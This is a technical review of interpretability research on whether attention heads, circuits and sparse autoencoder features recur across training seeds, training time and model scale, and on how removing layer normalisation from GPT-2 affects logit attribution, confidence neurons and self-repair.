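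The high scores in early layers also need careful interpretation. Bali and colleagues found that, within a single model, heads in the same layer are most alike in early and late layers and least alike in the middle layers. If all eight heads in a layer had the same pattern, each would get a score near 1.0 without having a specific counterpart. The procedure also lets several heads share one match, and it doesn't subtract the kind of baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used. The low scores are more informative. In the middle layers, many heads have no close match even after a search through the whole layer.

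### Weight decay and importance

Layers with larger query weights (the weights that produce the query vectors) tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 across the 8-layer configurations, and was −0.51 and −0.82 for the two versions of GPT-2 small. The values for 2-layer models are uninformative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

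This led Bali and colleagues to compare the optimiser Adam with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. AdamW clearly raised head stability in all the models without feed-forward layers and in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with them, but the gains were small in shallow models with feed-forward layers. The choice of optimiser hardly changed prediction quality on held-out text, yet it affects how well a finding about one head carries over to a retrained model.

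Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter. They zeroed each head in the reference model and, within each layer, correlated the resulting loss in prediction quality with the head's stability. The correlations became more negative in later layers, which means that the less stable heads there tended to be more important. If this pattern holds, the heads most worth explaining would be the least likely to recur. But the evidence is weak. Each correlation uses only 8 to 16 heads, and the researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy.

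### Why the residual stream scores higher

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the same inputs are to each other in two models' representations.

To calculate it, one runs *n* inputs through the first model and fills an *n* × *n* table K with the similarity of every pair of activation vectors. Bali and colleagues used

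Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The second model gives another table, L. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, K and L. If the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, all the distances are the same, so K = L and CKA is exactly 1.

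The head score and CKA are both cosines, but they cannot be compared directly. CKA compares the activations of whole layers and ignores any rotation, while the head score compares individual heads and allows only for reordering. If a pair of heads splits a computation differently in two models but adds the same vectors to the stream, the head score falls while CKA on the stream stays at 1. The two measures also have different chance levels. For both reasons, a CKA of 0.9 and a head score of 0.7 would not show that the stream is more stable than the heads.

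A fairer test would apply the same measure to both, for example by using CKA on each layer's combined attention output. The conclusion may still be right, since it would explain how models with different heads make similar predictions, but it holds only for a residual stream whose coordinates can rotate freely.

### A near-random rotation

Without that freedom, the residual stream is no longer stable across seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained Pythia-70M models, whose residual streams have 512 coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on the first model's activations usually reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than predicting their average would.

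McCann then ran the same text through both models and looked for the rotation R that brings their activations closest together:

R = the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖A_N O − A₀‖

Each row of A₀ holds one token's activations in the first model, A_N holds the same for the other model, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other model's activations.

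The fitted rotations look almost random. For any orthogonal matrix of size *d*,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where I is the identity matrix and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so the expected distance for *d* = 512 is about √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns different planes, also matched those of random rotations. This is what one would expect if each model started training in a random orientation and nothing later pulled the orientations together.

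Neither test proves that R is fully random. A permutation that moves all 512 coordinates in a single cycle would pass both, because its trace is zero and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. McCann ruled out this case separately by finding that R was only 7% closer to the nearest permutation than to the identity, as a random matrix would be. Other structure could remain, such as a few large coordinates that correspond between models. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the same work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the randomness claim in particular.

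If an autoencoder reconstructs a retrained model's activations well after a rotation, that is weak evidence that the same features are active on the same tokens. In a two-layer model that McCann trained on matching brackets, the autoencoder explained 98% to 99% of the variance in real activations from a retrained model after rotation, but it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

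A stricter test compares when individual features are active. In Pythia-70M, the correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rotation therefore recovers some of the correspondence but leaves much of it unexplained.

Rotation also did not make the models' parts interchangeable. McCann aligned the weights of the retrained bracket-matching models and used the effects of removing components from one model to predict the effects in another. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.52 to 0.69, well below the standard of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. The models shared their input and output weights, which should have made agreement easier.

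McCann has not tested models above 10 billion parameters, but writes that the account would be refuted at that scale if rotation failed to improve the reconstruction for a pair of open models.

### When heads form and where

Demanding the same attention table from two heads may be asking too much. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

- **functional:** they do the same job
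- **developmental:** they appear at the same point in training
- **positional:** they sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth
- **relational:** they connect to other components in the same way
- **configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

Trott considers the first the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The others can strengthen that claim or show exactly where two models differ.

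Trott tested timing and position on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. An induction head depends on such a head to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The study covered nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. The score of a head *h* on a text of *n* tokens is

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

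where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the token before it. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

In every seed and model size, the highest-scoring head began to specialise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher peaks. The layer in which heads formed was less regular. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and the pattern varied more between sizes than between seeds.

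The timing result is less precise than the fit suggests. Around the onset, checkpoints were saved only at steps 512 and 1,000, so the timing could differ between two models by nearly a factor of two without being detected. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will also correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so it is still an assumption that corresponding heads have the same function.

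Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared how a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers developed from four seeds. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. For each token in its context, they estimated how small changes to each of the 16 heads affected the model's prediction of that token, compared with its predictions overall. They then mapped the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar patterns close together. The same kinds of token, such as word endings and numbers, ended up in the same parts of the map in all four models, and the maps developed in similar ways. The researchers did not explain the remaining differences. Such a map can show that the models divide work among their heads similarly, but it does not show which heads correspond.

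### Algorithms that outlast their heads

A component can also stop performing its function during a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

One task was to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6) began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens. It suddenly stopped at 30 billion tokens, but the model could still do the task. Another task was to give a year later than the one in the prompt. Head 5.9 was the main head promoting the next item in a sequence, but it lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it.

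To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps. First, some heads detect the repeated name, John. A second group passes on which name it was and where it occurred. Finally, one set of heads copies the other name to the output while another lowers the probability of the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads in each role afresh, by their behaviour and by the harm done when they were ablated. They then calculated, for each step,

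share = effect of ablating the heads in that role / effect of ablating everything that could feed the same step

The shares stayed roughly constant after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. They were above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the others. The same steps appeared in the larger models, with small differences. For example, the larger models had heads that detect repeated names by attending to the earlier copy, which Pythia-160M lacked.

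A list of the attention heads in a circuit can become outdated as the same model continues training, while a description of the circuit's steps remains correct. The lists were more stable in larger models, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" still changed considerably late in training. Some of these changes may come from the analysis rather than the model.

The evidence for a constant algorithm has limits too. The researchers looked for roles already known from GPT-2, and with shares of 50% to 70%, the models may also reach the same answer in other ways. They chose tasks simple enough for small models, and they note that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. They also varied training time and model size within one family, not the seed. Two checkpoints from one run share their early training, so they are more likely to agree than models retrained from new seeds. Researchers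 could repeat the measurement on the public seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which don't share a training history.

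## Sparse autoencoder features across training seeds

Retraining a language model changes its neurons, its heads and the orientation of its residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also vary between training runs on the same language model. Two such SAEs receive identical activations, so researchers can compare them without first finding a rotation to align them, and any disagreement comes from the SAEs' own training.

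Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them check safety properties such as "the model will never lie". This hope assumes that a single correct list exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

### How an SAE works

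An SAE takes an activation vector h with *d* entries and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has *F* entries, where *F* is usually many times larger than *d*. Entry zᵢ is the activity of feature *i* and is never negative. Column *i* of W_dec, scaled to length one, is the feature's direction, or decoder vector. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus a constant.

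Training has to make ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero. In the older design, σ is ReLU and the loss includes a penalty on activity. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, use this version as their baseline:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A TopK SAE has no penalty. Its σ keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active features directly.

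### Matching features between two SAEs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, like the order of neurons in a layer, so researchers must match features between two SAEs before comparing them. They usually do this by cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which for vectors of length one is the dot product. They commonly count a similarity of 0.7 or above as a match, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. A match this close is very unlikely to arise by chance. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

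Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity, once using the decoder vectors and once using the encoder vectors (the rows of W_enc). They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. In each pair, the seed changed only the initial weights, and both SAEs saw the same data in the same order. Reshuffling the data as well could reduce the overlap further.

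The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature it was matched to in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. The absence of an SAE feature for some property is therefore poor evidence that the underlying language model doesn't represent that property.

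Larger dictionaries and larger values of *k* reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even with similar numbers of active features. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features were shared on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026) attribute the differences between seeds to a loss function with many local optima, and suggest that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes this worse.

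A shared seed can also make SAEs look more alike. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and their success probably depends partly on the shared starting weights.

### How often a feature comes back

Comparing two SAEs can't show whether a feature appears in half of all runs or in almost all of them. To address this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. Here too, the seed changed only the initial weights.

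They took one SAE as the anchor and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its features:

p̂ᵢ = (number of the other 95 SAEs containing a feature with cosine ≥ 0.7 to feature *i*) / 95

The mean was about 0.75. A feature counted as stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 45–52% | 8–10% |
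| Tokens on which an average feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations containing the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations containing the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The first row gives ranges because Gerasimov and colleagues report two sets of figures for this setting. The last two rows count words in explanations that a language model wrote for the features. Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles.

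Gerasimov and colleagues' results do peak at the stable and unstable ends, but 38% to 47% of features fall between the two groups, which is more than the "relatively few" they describe. For the overall mean to be 0.75, these intermediate features must reappear in roughly 60% to 65% of runs on average.

To find out which features matter, the researchers set some of them to zero in z and measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction still explained. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage on both measures. The number of activations removed can't explain this, because four average unstable features are active on more tokens (4 × 0.18%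 = 0.72%) than one stable feature (0.44%).

The masking test averages over ordinary text, so it could miss a feature that matters greatly in rare situations. Rare features are also the hardest to reproduce. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) compared TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the matched features by how often they were active. The rarest group, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most common group. If a model has a feature for some rare and dangerous behaviour, a single SAE may well miss it, and the omission would barely change the result of the masking test.

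### Why 30% and 0.75 are hard to compare

Both numbers measure the share of one SAE's features found in another, though the mean reappearance rate averages that share over the other 95 SAEs. But the experiments differ in almost every other way. Llama 3 8B is much larger than GPT-2, and its SAEs had eight times as many features and were trained on the output of a feed-forward layer instead of the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to agree, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not. Pairing features one to one matters little by comparison, because Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they tried it.

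The gap is smaller where the set-ups are more similar. On Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 57% of the features at layer 7 as stable, which implies a mean reappearance rate of at least 0.54. Paulo and Belrose's figure for the same model and dictionary size was 42%, though their SAEs were trained on activations from a different part of the model.

The share of features that match between two SAEs can depend on how a match is defined. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. Between the SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also had both cosine similarities above 0.7. With 5 million tokens, that stricter share was 2%, although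 reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained by reconstruction, the usual measure, long before its individual features stop changing.

When Gerasimov and colleagues extended sparse autoencoder training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Two sets of axes for one plane

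A feature can be missing from a second SAE either because the second SAE does not represent that part of the activation space at all or because it uses different directions to represent it.

Suppose some of the activations lie in a plane. SAE A describes the plane with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and SAE B uses 60°, 180° and 300°. An SAE needs at least three features to reach every point in the plane, because feature activities can't be negative. The table shows how each SAE can build points at distance 1 from the centre.

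| Point | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 × (0°) | 1.00 × (60°) + 1.00 × (300°) |
| 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (300°) |
| 60° | 1.00 × (0°) + 1.00 × (120°) | 1.00 × (60°) |

Every feature in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in B, a cosine of 0.5, so no features count as shared under the matching rule. Yet either set can represent any point in the plane with at most two active features. A real encoder would only approximate the activations this requires, but if the data are spread evenly around the circle, the two SAEs do equally well by symmetry. The initial weights then determine which set training finds.

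If the data were concentrated at 0°, 120° and 240°, training a ReLU SAE would favour A, because the penalty at those points is proportional to total activity, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has no such penalty and can use either set. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds, and why overlap falls as *k* grows. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%.

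They found signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2, though in far more than two dimensions. In equal-sized sets of decoder vectors, unstable features occupied an effective 450 to 500 or so of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. The directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own best directions did.

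Subspaces this large overlap considerably by chance, since a random 450-dimensional subspace captures 59% of a vector's squared length on average. The close agreement with each SAE's own best directions is therefore more informative than a high captured share would be. This agreement is supported by a second test, in which a linear classifier trained to recognise the unstable decoder vectors of one SAE recognised those of another almost as well.

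Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Across seeds, the SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that ambiguity within a subspace is enough to produce unstable features, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

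If this account is right, a claim about the subspace can hold across seeds even when claims about its individual features do not. A researcher could use either SAE to remove all the information in the plane, but a feature at 120° would be a product of the particular SAE rather than evidence that the model has a special direction there.

### Plausible explanations from untrained models

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features have clear explanations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard by training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights.

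For 100 features from each SAE, a language model read examples of text that activated the feature, wrote an explanation, and then used it to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar. They overlapped for the largest model, with a clearer gap for the smaller ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, which gave scores close to chance.

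The control suggests that random models do so well because a random network still gives a word such as "trainers" much the same vector each time it occurs, so an SAE can find an easily explained feature for it. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they spread over more tokens in later layers. They conclude that average explanation scores can't establish that SAEs learn anything from the model's training, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

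Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high explanation scores. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features either. In a test on artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

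### Making SAEs agree

The most direct remedy, though it takes more compute, is to train many SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from many runs, removed near-duplicates and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on two standard benchmarks (0.85 against 0.82 on the explanation benchmark) and slightly worse on two others. Some of its features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction.

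Other remedies restrict the solutions a single SAE can learn. An ordered dictionary is trained so that its first few features reconstruct the activations as well as possible by themselves, then its first few dozen, and so on. This gives each feature a definite place in the order. A related design, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, raised the share of stable features on GPT-2 from 52% to 72% but lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876. Ordering wouldn't resolve the plane example if the data were evenly spread, because no direction would reconstruct the data better than any other.

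An anchored dictionary ties each feature to typical training examples, which its designers call archetypes. They developed it for vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from it on text. In their comparison, a plain ReLU SAE had the highest share of stable features, at 81%, but explained only 83% of the variance.

Song and colleagues disagree with Paulo and Belrose about which SAE design is most consistent across seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities, a score called PW-MCC. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, among the highest of seven designs and above the standard ReLU SAE. Song and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose's 30% as a result for standard SAEs, although it came from TopK SAEs. Part of the disagreement may come from features that are almost never active. Song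 and colleagues found many more of these in the ReLU SAE, where they lowered the average score. The two teams also tuned their SAEs differently, so the ranking remains unsettled.

Their theoretical argument for TopK depends on a condition that real activations may not meet. If every activation is an exact weighted sum of *k* features, and no two different combinations of *k* features give the same result, then enough data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. Three features in one plane violate this condition at *k* = 2, because the theorem allows negative weights and any two of the three can then produce every point in the plane.

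Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be a priority, because otherwise researchers have to interpret a new set of features after every run, and any circuit built from those features is unstable too. In the 2026 version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they ask for a consistency score to be a standard metric alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical. They see an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activation space that need not match the features the model itself uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful division is more valuable if it is stable.

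That reply is persuasive, but consistency is an imperfect measure of correctness. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, SAEs with twice as many features as the data contained matched the true features closely (0.95) but each other less well (0.77), since each run could learn different near-copies of the same feature. Conversely, starting every SAE from the same seed would raise agreement without making any feature more accurate.

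## GPT-2 with layer normalisation removed

Changing a model's architecture is a harder test of a finding than changing its seed. Layer normalisation is a convenient first case because researchers have removed it from trained GPT-2 models and can run the same analysis with and without it.

### Sharing out a score

Because the residual stream is a running total of component outputs, direct logit attribution can split a token's logit (its score before softmax) into contributions from each component.

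Let r = c₁ + c₂ + … be the final vector, with one term per component, and let w be the token's row of the output matrix. After absorbing the mean and the learned parameters into neighbouring matrices, what remains of the final normalisation is division by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of r. Leaving out constants,

logit = w·r / S = w·c₁ / S + w·c₂ / S + …

Each term on the right is one component's attribution. The terms add up to the logit only because the calculation holds S fixed. S actually depends on every component, so removing one component changes all the other terms.

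Suppose r = (3, 4), the model normalises r by dividing it by its length, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result. The length is 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that wrote (0, 4) gets an attribution of 0/5 = 0. But removing it leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the logit rises to 3/3 = 1.0. The component's true direct effect, the logit with it minus the logit without it, is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

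| Component | Attribution | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The attributions add up to the logit and the true effects do not, which is part of the method's appeal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general rule. If an ablation changes the scale from S to S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in attribution

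In the example this is (5/3 − 1) × 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, the whole of the rise.

### Taking normalisation out of a trained model

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the layer normalisation scale in GPT-2 small with a constant, its average over some ordinary text. Replacing it in every layer at once broke the model, but replacing it one layer at a time, with some fine-tuning after each step, worked.

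Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They first removed the normalisation before each feed-forward layer, working from the first layer to the last. They then removed the normalisation that feeds the queries and keys, then the one that feeds the values, and finally the one before the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, they did this between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step. They also added a training penalty to discourage the scale from varying between token positions.

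The researchers also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact. The table gives the loss on text from the Pile, a large mixed dataset, after they removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
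| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing layer normalisation raises the loss slightly, and in GPT-2 large most of the increase comes from the fine-tuning rather than the removal. Heimersheim estimated that a rise of 0.05 in GPT-2 small's loss is comparable to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control, which was fine-tuned with layer normalisation kept.

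On the unfiltered Pile, however, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss hardly changed (1.09 compared with 1.01). Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three of the 10,000 sequences, which contained tabs, form feeds or unusual runs of line breaks that were missing from the fine-tuning text. In one of them, a C++ header file, the loss was about 30 at the first tabs and later exceeded a million on single tokens.

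A loss that large is impossible with ordinary normalisation, because dividing by the scale limits the length of the vector that reaches the output matrix, and so limits the logits. Dividing by a constant removes this limit, so the normalisation-free model approximates GPT-2 XL well on ordinary text but very badly on some rare inputs.

Later studies have removed normalisation with other methods. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that removing all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with a modified attention function increased loss by only 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removes normalisation gradually, and one version keeps the final normalisation to anchor the scale. Keeping it should prevent runaway logits, but it also makes direct logit attribution inexact.

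### How wrong attribution is

Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's attribution to the correct token with its true direct effect in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated the error as the average absolute difference divided by the average absolute effect. The error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the model without layer normalisation.

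With a constant scale, the two quantities are the same by definition, so the zero was guaranteed and the 49% is the finding. The intervals for the original (30% to 66%) and the control (39% to 75%) overlap heavily, so there is little sign that fine-tuning itself made attribution worse.

The size of the error also depends on the method used to remove a head. Baroni and colleagues subtracted the head's whole output, which amounts to zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation disturbs the scale more than other kinds of ablation do, and they recommend either avoiding it or freezing the scale during an ablation. The error might well be smaller with mean ablation.

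The error also affects some uses of attribution more than others. Changing the scale multiplies all the logits by the same factor (ignoring the constant that LayerNorm's learned shift adds), so it cannot change their order. If attribution implies that "Mary" would still have a higher logit than "John" without a certain head's direct contribution, that is correct. But the difference between the two logits can be badly wrong, and so can any claim that the head supplies a certain percentage of the score.

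This is roughly how researchers defend current practice. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) leaves out the effect of the final normalisation when scoring heads in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3, on the grounds that the normalisation acts almost like a common rescaling at each step. The paper treats this as an approximation and checks it with a second method.

Direct logit attribution can mislead even when it measures a direct effect exactly. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer in which later components erase the output of an early head. Attribution still credits the head with that output, and removing layer normalisation does not fix this.

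Attribution patching was a surprise. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate its results from a gradient:

estimated effect = (gradient of the output with respect to the activation) · (new activation − old activation)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, and many researchers blamed normalisation for breaking that assumption. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the "John and Mary" kind, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates better. The average improvement over the control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Other non-linear parts of the model must be causing most of the error in the residual stream.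 They tested only the residual stream, where the method was already known to do badly, so normalisation could still matter when patching single heads.

### Neurons that work through the scale

In the (3, 4) example, the component (0, 4) lowers the logit from 1.0 to 0.6, even though it writes in a direction that the output ignores. Some neurons in language models, called "entropy neurons" or confidence neurons, do the same thing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

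The output matrix of GPT-2 small has about a dozen directions, out of 768, that barely affect any logit. A confidence neuron in the last layer has large weights and writes almost entirely into these directions. When it is active, the final vector gets longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger scale and all the logits shrink together. This makes the model less confident without changing its top token. For example, if logits of 4, 2 and 0 shrink to 2, 1 and 0, the top token's probability falls from 87% to 67%.

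To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, once letting the scale respond and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had similar effects on the loss. For six confidence neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution would have made these neurons look unimportant.

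One of these confidence neurons seems to act as a hedge by making the model's predictions less certain. When Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens twice, the model became very confident on the second pass. Stopping this neuron from rising above its first-pass average cut the entropy (uncertainty) of the predictions by up to another 70%. Stolfo and colleagues also found confidence neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, but RMSNorm also divides by the scale, so the difference doesn't matter here.

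The mechanism cannot work with a constant scale, and Baroni and colleagues confirmed that it doesn't. The same three neurons stood out in the original GPT-2 medium, the control and the normalisation-free model. Ablating all three lowered the entropy by over 3% in the original while changing the loss by only 0.1%, but changed neither in the normalisation-free model.

Yet these neurons kept their large weights and still wrote mostly into the ignored directions. Someone who identified confidence neurons from the weights alone would find three in a model where they do nothing. A search for large weights, which works in GPT-2, would also miss the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected entropy neurons in newer models by where they write, and found that those in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons.

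GPT-2 medium became more confident after layer normalisation was removed. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy widened. The lost confidence neurons explain only part of the damage. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the normalisation-free model, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained. GPT-2 XL fits this pattern less well. Its entropy fell by only 0.015, less than in the control, and ablating its top three confidence neurons had the opposite effect from that in smaller models.

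### Which findings depend on normalisation

The account of confidence neurons depends entirely on normalisation. Self-repair also depends partly on it. In self-repair, ablating a head lowers the logit by less than the head's attribution predicts. If a head's attribution is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Researchers had explained this as later heads and neurons compensating for the ablated head.

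Rushing and Nanda showed that the layer normalisation scale alone can produce self-repair. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced the scale on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. A smaller scale makes the remaining components' contributions to the logits larger, which partly offsets the loss of the head. The last attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel in this model, so no later component could have compensated for the head.

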